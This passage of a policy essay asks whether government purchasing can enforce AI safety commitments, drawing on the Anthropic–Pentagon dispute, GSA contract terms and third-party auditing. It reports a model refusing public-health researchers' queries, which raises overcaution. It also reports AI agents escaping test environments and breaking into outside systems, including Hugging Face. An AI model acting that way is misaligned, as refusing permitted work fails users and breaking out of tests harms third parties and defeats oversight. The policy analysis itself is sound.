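| Appeals and pauses for high-impact AI | People affected by official decisions | The agency's own review and public reporting |
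| Means of human oversight; summaries of recorded steps | People affected, and the agency | An audit trail that officials can read |
| Measuring and disclosing political bias | Political neutrality | The vendor's own measurements |
| Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | The quality and neutrality of answers | The vendor's word; government tests if officials run them |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | The agency; the public only indirectly | The vendor's report |
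| Government tests for safety | The agency; the public only indirectly | Automated tests, if officials run them |

No term in the table exists mainly to protect the public at large from dangerous capabilities.

A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of gaining "actual knowledge" of it. This is fair to a vendor that honestly missed a problem, but a vendor that rarely checks its own systems will have less to report. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of compliance, as it is when guard companies report their own shootings. But an agency can test a model from an office as often as it likes, while a convoy manager in Afghanistan could not test guards that way.

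The company that made the safety promises may also have no duties under the contract. Agencies often buy a finished product from a contractor that builds on another developer's model. The final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued during the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That rule makes sense for protecting data, but safety commitments come from the model's author. If a contractor ran Hollin's model on its own servers and Hollin never saw the agency's data, the clause would apparently not apply to Hollin.

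The main contractor would still be responsible. It might have to report that Hollin's latest model had weaker safeguards, but it would depend on Hollin for that information. The Legal 500 advises contractors to require suppliers to provide such information in their agreements. A small contractor may find it hard to get those terms from a large developer.

GSA has also capped what a vendor owes towards the cost of removing its system if the government ends an order because of the vendor's failings. The cap is 25 per cent of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. Losing future federal business could cost the vendor much more.

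### Why the public is missing from the list

The gap fits the administration's wider policy on AI. In the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order includes measures to defend government systems and critical infrastructure against new cyber threats, but favors voluntary cooperation with companies. It expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

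That disclaimer concerns licensing, not purchasing. The White House has already used a purchasing rule to pursue political neutrality, and it could use a similar rule to ask vendors to keep their safety commitments without requiring anyone to get a licence.

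## When the buyer wants fewer limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Defense Department tried to use its purchasing power to make the AI vendor Anthropic drop limits on the use of its language model, Claude. When Anthropic refused to let the Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the government tried to shut the company out of all federal and defence work. Two courts have since reached different conclusions about whether that was lawful.

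### What the Department had bought

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

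The Department used a version called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into the model, so it probably would not have known if the Department had broken the terms. It also could not change the model or shut it down after delivery.

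### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

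On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order left Michael little room to make an exception for one company.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, the Department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Department's partners. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is essential.

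Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

### What rival vendors agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon then said it would cut ties with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his remark is weak evidence of what the layer does. Judge Lin did not set out the deal's terms.

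Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so rivals that signed after it presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. Accepting that term wouldn't stop a vendor from adding technical safeguards. Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

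### From not buying to blacklisting

A customer that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Department's freedom to choose one. But between 27 February and 3 March the government took four steps that went beyond changing suppliers.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk under two laws.

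Congress passed the older law, Section 3252 of title 10, because it feared suppliers might introduce malicious code or counterfeit parts. The law lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert those systems. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

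The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Agencies can use it to exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as main contracts.

Suppose a shipbuilder uses Claude to analyse sensor data for the Navy and to answer questions from people who buy its pleasure boats. If the Navy stopped buying Claude for itself, the shipbuilder could keep using it for both. Under the FASCSA determination, a contracting officer can tell the shipbuilder to remove Claude from the Navy work. Hegseth's announcement, read literally, would have made the shipbuilder stop using Claude for its boat buyers too or lose the Navy as a customer.

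| Measure | Whom it restricts | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another vendor | Only the Department | Nobody disputed the power |
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Unlawful retaliation, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
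| Section 3252 designation | Contractors and subcontractors on national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| FASCSA determination | Contractors and subcontractors, in their work for the Department | Upheld by the appeals court in Washington, 2–1 |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation in the San Francisco case, and on 27 August ruled against all three.

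She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The Department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating the contract.

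Officials' own behaviour counted against them. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which he is unlikely to have written if he believed the company might sabotage American weapons.

The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the determination, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. It upheld the determination on 25 September.

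Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a potential military operation would break its terms. The Department feared that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority considered that risk sufficient, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

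According to Mondaq, the majority agreed that the Department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but held that this did not change the outcome.

The D.C. Circuit did not have to reject Judge Lin's reading of Section 3252, because FASCSA is worded more broadly. But the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion.

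Lin's view seems better supported. In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. But Hegseth had first threatened the designation over the contract term. The appeals court was also reviewing only the FASCSA determination, not Trump's order or Hegseth's announcement.

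They also treated the same incidents differently. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose questions Claude refused, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The record before her showed only that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had then confirmed that the company had no objection.

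### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is that voters choose the President and Congress writes the law, so a supplier nobody elected should not add its own prohibitions to those in the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The limits also create practical problems. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under fire can't wait for that call to be answered. The Department can also become subject to a limit it didn't choose if a contractor builds Claude into a larger product.

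Michael has since described limits that go well beyond the two in the court's account. He told CNBC on 20 November that the terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant older terms, since the two sides never signed the contract in which Anthropic would have dropped most of them.

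Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. This is a claim about the product, which its maker is well placed to judge, and a better model could make the limit unnecessary. The Department could test the claim itself, and it already evaluated each new Claude model before using it.

On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about a person and use a model to assemble them into a detailed picture of that person's life. The democratic argument is harder to answer here, because Congress decides what the law should forbid, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority over that decision. But a company can decline to sell something without claiming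 authority over the buyer.

The democratic argument therefore supports buying from a vendor that sets fewer limits, and perhaps keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military products. It does not justify making a company that sells boots to the Army stop using Claude in its accounts department. The government no longer defends that part of Hegseth's announcement.

### Where the dispute stands

By late November 2026 the FASCSA determination was in force, while a permanent injunction blocked the other three measures. Contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, but the Department had already asked some to certify that they weren't using it.

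On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would give Anthropic only the right to compete for defence work, since no court has ordered the Department to buy Claude.

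The separation has been slow and incomplete. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities". According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, was starting to use Mythos, an Anthropic model for finding security flaws in software.

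### Usage limits and other safety commitments

The Department and Anthropic were arguing over a usage limit, which restricts what the customer may do. Most other safety commitments restrict the developer, which might promise to test a model before release, protect it from theft, or withhold it until adequate safeguards exist.

A vendor can keep a promise to limit how its models are used and break a promise to test them, or do the reverse. Hollin, the invented developer that promised to test whether its models help with biological weapons, could accept "all lawful uses" and still run every test. It could also refuse to sell to the military and quietly skip the tests. The Pentagon's demand is therefore weak evidence of whether it would object to a vendor's testing or security measures.

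Safeguards inside the model are harder to separate from usage limits, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will sometimes refuse a customer who has a good reason for asking. The CDC studies dangerous diseases, so its researchers may well have run into a filter meant to stop people from making biological weapons, though Judge Lin did not describe the prompts. If so, the appeals court counted a safeguard against catastrophic misuse as evidence that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

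Vendors could find this awkward, since GSA's new clause requires them to report a weakened safeguard. A vendor can meet both demands by relaxing a filter for vetted government users and keeping it for the public. But a vendor that can't easily make a separate version might weaken the filter for everyone.

### A buyer that wanted restraint and a buyer that did not

Governments that wrote the Code into guard contracts were asking armed contractors to be more careful, but in the Anthropic dispute the vendor wanted the limits and the government wanted them removed. In both cases, the people with the most to lose had no say in the contract. They included drivers in Baghdad, where Blackwater worked, and Americans whose records an agency might search using Anthropic's models.

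The Department also acted much faster against Anthropic than it usually does against guard companies. Army and Air Force officials could not recall suspending or debarring a guard company. Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic one week after giving it an ultimatum.

Circumstances explain some of the difference. Anthropic announced its refusal, so the Department didn't have to detect it, and Hegseth believed he had plenty of other vendors. But he also cared about the outcome far more than most officials seem to care about whether a guard company complies with the Code, so penalties are rare in private security partly because officials lack the will to impose them.

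Anthropic still kept the two limits after the threat, though it estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Whether a buyer wants more safety or less, it can't count on a financial penalty to sway a company that is prepared to lose money over a principle.

Other vendors may be easier to pressure. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A vendor considering a new usage limit now has to weigh the risk of losing defence contractors as customers, as well as the Department itself.

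Hegseth needed only a memorandum to order that every Defense Department AI contract include "any lawful use" language. A defense secretary could also use a memorandum to require vendors to test their models for catastrophic risks.

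## Could purchasing power enforce AI safety commitments?

Hegseth's January memorandum showed how easily a large buyer can put one sentence into every AI contract. A sentence requiring vendors to keep their safety commitments would change what they do only if five things were true:

1. The vendor has made a commitment precise enough for a contract.
2. Somebody other than the vendor can tell whether it is keeping the commitment.
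3. The buyer will refuse or end a contract if the vendor falls short.
4. The vendor needs the sale enough to care.
5. The buyer wants the commitment kept.

If any of the five is false, the sentence probably won't achieve much.

### What vendors have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had agreed to voluntary promises about their most advanced models. The text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More companies had signed up by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

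Each company promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below those thresholds.

That last promise would be very hard to break. The company chooses the threshold, and it may go ahead if it judges the remaining risk to be below that threshold. A buyer who alleged a breach would have to show that the company had judged its model too dangerous by its own threshold and released it anyway. The company may also change its approach, as long as it explains the change publicly.

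Other parts are precise enough that an official could check them, such as whether a company has published a framework, whether the framework contains thresholds, and whether the company assessed a model before releasing it. The companies also agreed to give their home governments some details that they cannot publish, which would help an American agency buying from an American developer.

AI companies' own frameworks are more detailed, but a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, whereas a guard company can't amend the Code by itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If an agency's contract had required Anthropic to follow its framework "as amended", dropping the pledge would not have been a breach. With a dated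 copy of the framework in the contract, Anthropic would have had to keep the pledge, renegotiate or give up the work.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with the leaders of six technology companies, mostly covers how companies organise their safety work. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers. A company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses both, and a board committee receives the reports.

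Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An agency could make it legally binding by copying its four layers into a contract. The agency could then easily check whether a vendor had an auditor and a committee, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the auditor had looked hard for problems. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, while auditors of guard companies at least work from a published standard.

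The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is another candidate. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A European buyer could reasonably ask vendors to follow its safety chapter. An American agency is less likely to do so, because GSA already makes vendors disclose changes to a model made to satisfy a foreign government.

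| Source of the promise | What an official could check | What the vendor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Whether the vendor published a framework and assessed the model before release | The thresholds, and whether a model crosses them |
| A company's own framework | Whatever a dated copy specifies | The content, and any later change |
| White House accord | Whether the vendor has an auditor and a board committee | Which auditor it hires and how that auditor tests |

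Vendors have made procedural promises that a contract could include, but their promises to hold back a dangerous model depend heavily on their own judgement. A buyer that wanted a firmer commitment would have to draft the terms itself.

### Who could check

Safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Private security companies also choose and pay the bodies that certify them, but those bodies need accreditation.

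In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work as "embedded assessors". Researchers quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the access much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

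OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

Even narrow access might be enough to answer a specific question, such as whether OpenAI ran a particular test before a release. It would be much less useful for finding out whether employees had noticed a danger and kept quiet. The buyer would also need assessors to have permission to report to it, because assessors who can report a breach only to OpenAI do not help the buyer enforce anything.

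State laws may increase the number of independent checkers. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the work on auditors.

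Neither law seems to require developers to hire anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom separately asked his advisers whether the state should make large developers host verifiers in their laboratories, which suggests that the law did not already require it. On 18 November the advisers recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

They also recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of the auditing nonprofit METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies to get more work. If the state assigned auditors, a company could not punish a strict one by hiring another next time.

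The federal government could check AI models itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Trump's June 2026 order tells agencies to set up a framework through which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants to make government reviews compulsory and argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them.

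But government testers can face pressure too. The White House recently asked staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to one of its own offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Those staff might find it awkward to fail a model the White House was keen to buy.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A government contract could be one of those tools. An evaluator that finds a breach has no way to punish it, so it would have to be in contact with the government buyer, which can withhold money but may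 otherwise never hear of the breach. The Defense Department and one body that certified guard companies had no such contact.

At the end of 2026, a buyer would struggle to verify most safety commitments without relying on the vendor or on people the vendor chose. That could change for some commitments in 2027 and 2028, if California's verifiers turn out to be good and developers have to give them access.

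### Would a buyer walk away?

No government is known to have ended a guard contract because the company broke the Code. But an American agency has already shown that it can drop a major AI vendor quickly. During the Pentagon dispute, GSA terminated Anthropic's OneGov agreement, which had made Claude available to all three branches of government through a pre-negotiated contract, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*.

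GSA did this after the president had ordered agencies to stop using Claude. A contracting officer who learned that a vendor had skipped a safety test would more likely have a working chatbot, satisfied users and no instructions from superiors. That officer would be more like the Swiss embassy in South America, which kept its guards after their employer broke a promise to join the Association.

The officer would have one advantage over the embassy, because a chatbot is usually easier to replace than guards. GSA's terms on exporting data should make switching easier. But an agency that has built a model into its daily work may still need months to switch, and the replacement may be no safer. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from testing environments and attacked outside systems. If several leading vendors have broken similar promises, an agency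 that excluded all of them might have no good model left to buy.

Officials would therefore probably find it easier to refuse a vendor before the award than to end a contract later. Small penalties would also be more credible than termination, because an official can withhold part of a payment while colleagues keep using the software.

### How much the vendor needs the sale

Anthropic's 2025 defence agreement was worth up to $200 million. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled to a full year, was $14 billion in February 2026. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

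| Annualised revenue | Whole $200 million as a share | Average per year over the two-year agreement |
|---|---|---|
| $14 billion, February 2026 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Over $65 billion, July 2026 | About 0.3% | About 0.15% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because the agreement ran for two years, though even that comparison assumes the Department would have spent the full amount. By contrast, DynCorp once got nearly all its revenue from two American departments.

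These ratios leave out a lot. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of the defence agreement. The measures threatened its reputation and its business with defence contractors and other agencies. A defence contract can also bring security clearances and access to work that a company can't get elsewhere.

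But much of that extra pressure came from measures that a court has since blocked. An ordinary purchasing rule would affect only the agency's own contracts unless other buyers copied it, as private clients in Iraq did when they began to require membership of the Association.

Other buyers may not follow the federal government's lead. In March 2026 Newsom ordered California's chief information security officer to review federal supply chain designations independently. If the state decides that a company is not a risk, it may keep buying from it, according to The Indian Express' *What to Know About California's Executive Order on AI*. California could use this power to protect a vendor that the federal government had punished for keeping a safety limit, but another state could use a similar power to protect one punished for breaking a safety promise.

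The size of the sale matters most when a commitment is expensive. Suppose the fictional developer Hollin earns $30 million a year in profit from government contracts, and the tests it promised to run cost $5 million a year. Hollin saves money by running the tests if skipping them carries more than a one-in-six chance of losing the contracts, since one-sixth of $30 million is $5 million. A buyer that noticed half of all skipped tests and ended the contracts in half of those cases would raise the chance to one in four, which is enough.

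Suppose Hollin runs the tests and its new model fails them. Keeping its promise would mean holding the model back for three months, which would cost $400 million in profit. Losing every government contract for five years would cost only $150 million. If Hollin cared only about money, it would release the model, even if it were certain to be caught and punished.

A purchasing rule can therefore plausibly make a large vendor run tests, publish results and report incidents, but it is unlikely to make the vendor delay a valuable product. Fines could be much larger than the value of a lost contract. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Ten days at the maximum would equal the ceiling of Anthropic's defence agreement.

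Smaller contractors depend more on government business. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a hypothetical 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, the company would have been responsible for the developer of the underlying model, even though it used that model on standard terms it could not negotiate. A purchasing rule would put far more pressure on this company than on the developer, but the company can't change how the developer trains or tests the model.

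### Does the government want the commitments kept?

The Trump administration has mostly used its purchasing power to reduce the limits vendors place on AI systems. Under GSA's March draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, that could have barred a policy of refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. GSA later softened the draft in many ways, but the original shows how a purchasing rule can weaken a safety commitment that the buyer sees as an obstacle.

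The November 2026 elections may change what Congress wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 to 44 and hold at least 259 seats in the House. They could try to pass a law setting a safety condition for federal purchases. But Trump can veto a bill, and until January 2029 his appointees will run the agencies that buy AI. The House also once voted to require guard companies to have certificates, but the final law was much weaker.

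States may be more willing. Newsom's March order gave California's agencies 120 days to write certification criteria for AI vendors that want state contracts. Mondaq's *Executive Order N-5-26* explains that vendors must describe their safeguards against harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The order is meant to use the state's purchasing power to "shape market behavior". It applies to vendors nationwide, but only for new contracts.

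This is close to a safety condition, though the list omits dangerous capabilities. California could add them as a fourth area, but it would still have only the vendor's own description of its safeguards. A company could therefore satisfy the state with a well-written policy that it did not follow.

Newsom also asked for ways to disqualify vendors that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. This approach is stronger in one respect, because a judge rather than the vendor decides whether the company broke the law. But it is slow, because the state has to wait for a judgment.

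In Congress, Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The bill would use purchasing power for security, but the ban would depend on where a model comes from, not on how carefully its developer tested it.

Critics worry that safety conditions could overlook some harms and shut out some vendors. A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. It also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI from federal contracts.

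### Dangers that arise before the sale

Even a determined buyer is limited by what its contract covers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model. An agency with a contract for ChatGPT would have had no rights over that model, and the incident need not have changed the product its officials used.

Lieu's bill has a similar gap, although he introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the Hugging Face attack began inside a test.

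A contract can cover more of a vendor's conduct if it sets conditions for the company as well as for the product. In private security, the Defense Department's clause covers only work under the contract, while membership of the Association covers a company's work for every client. An AI buyer that wanted its conditions to cover how a vendor trains its models and uses them internally would need to require something like membership.

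Vendors could fairly object that paying for a pensions chatbot does not entitle an agency to influence how they run their laboratories. The six companies that signed the White House accord have weaker grounds to object in principle, because they have already promised to monitor their models during training. The agency would also need clear legal authority, since the government had to concede that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

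### A sample clause

A drafter who accepted these limits would concentrate on tests and reports. A clause might read:

1. Before it releases a frontier model, or gives one access to outside systems for internal work or testing, the developer will test the model for the biological, chemical and cyber dangers in Annex A, using the methods dated there.
2. An independent evaluator, whom the agency chooses from a public register, will confirm within 30 days whether the developer ran the tests and reported the results accurately. The evaluator may report directly to the agency.
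3. The developer will tell the agency within 72 hours if it skips a test or if one of its models enters a computer system without permission.
4. A contractor that supplies another company's model must obtain the developer's signature to terms 1 to 3. A cloud provider must protect the model from theft and keep the records that the evaluator needs.
5. The agency will apply the penalties in Annex B unless a senior official publishes reasons for not doing so.

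The annex fixes the tests for the life of the contract, so the developer can't make them easier by rewriting its own framework. The evaluator confirms the tests after release. If the developer had to wait for approval, the evaluator would control the release date, and a large vendor would probably refuse to sign. For the same reason, the clause doesn't forbid the developer from releasing a model that fails.

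The fourth term divides the work so that each company is responsible for what it controls. As The Legal 500 notes, one company may develop a model, another host it and a third build it into the product that the agency buys. A reseller can't test how a model behaved during training, and a cloud provider usually has no say in when the developer releases it.

| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A late report | The agency withholds 5 per cent of the monthly payment until the report arrives |
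| A skipped test | No new orders, and no upgrade to the untested model, until the developer runs the test |
| A second skipped test within a year, or refusing the evaluator access | The agency does not renew the contract and records the reason where other agencies can see it |
| A knowingly false statement about a test | The agency ends the contract and considers barring the company from new ones |

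The agency could use the second penalty without losing its service if the old model kept running. GSA asked for simultaneous access to old and new models in its March draft, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government*, and a safety clause could include the same term.

False statements could cost a company far more than the contract. The White House budget office has called compliance with its AI rules "material to contract eligibility and payment", a phrase that could expose contractors to the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A safety clause could use the same phrase. The government would still have to prove that the company knew its statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out or recklessly disregarded the truth.

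Suppose a reseller supplies an agency with a pensions chatbot that uses Hollin's model, and Hollin rushes out a new model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. Under GSA's existing terms, Hollin might not have had to report this. Under the sample clause, it has 72 hours to report that it skipped the test. If it doesn't, the evaluator asks for the test records and finds none. The reseller can't move the chatbot to the new model, and Hollin gets no new orders through this contract. A $5 million test would probably cost Hollin less than the lost business, so it would have good reason to run the test.

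If Hollin runs the test and the new model fails, the agency learns the result and can keep the old model, but Hollin can still sell the new one to the public. The danger remains, but because of the clause, the government knows about it and could warn others or act under some other law.

### Cost, competition, politics and split products

The tests themselves may add little cost for large developers. Many already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out. The tests would burden small developers more, so the clause could apply only above a certain size. Lieu's bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Anthropic's policy framework, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would apply to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget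 above $1 billion. A high threshold partly addresses the worry about moats, but it would exempt a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

Fewer vendors would bid, at least at first. The agency could limit the loss by announcing the clause early, as the State Department did in 2013 with its membership rule, and by giving winners a few months to arrange an evaluator. Open-weight models are harder to cover with the clause. Their developer may have no contract with anybody, so a contractor who had downloaded a model could not get the signature that the fourth term requires. The agency could accept an independent test of the contractor's copy instead. That would show whether the model was dangerous, but it would give the developer no reason to be careful while training the next one.

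Political change is a more serious objection. The State Department's membership rule has lasted since 2015 through three changes of president, perhaps because few voters have heard of it. AI safety is much better known, and an administration that disliked the clause could drop it from new contracts and decline to enforce it in old ones. Publishing reasons for each exception would reveal this but not prevent it. A statute like Switzerland's would last longer, but Congress could also limit what buyers may do. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek a court order to halt a model and would bar all other federal agencies from suspending it. It is unclear whether that would stop an agency from suspending its own use of a model it had bought.

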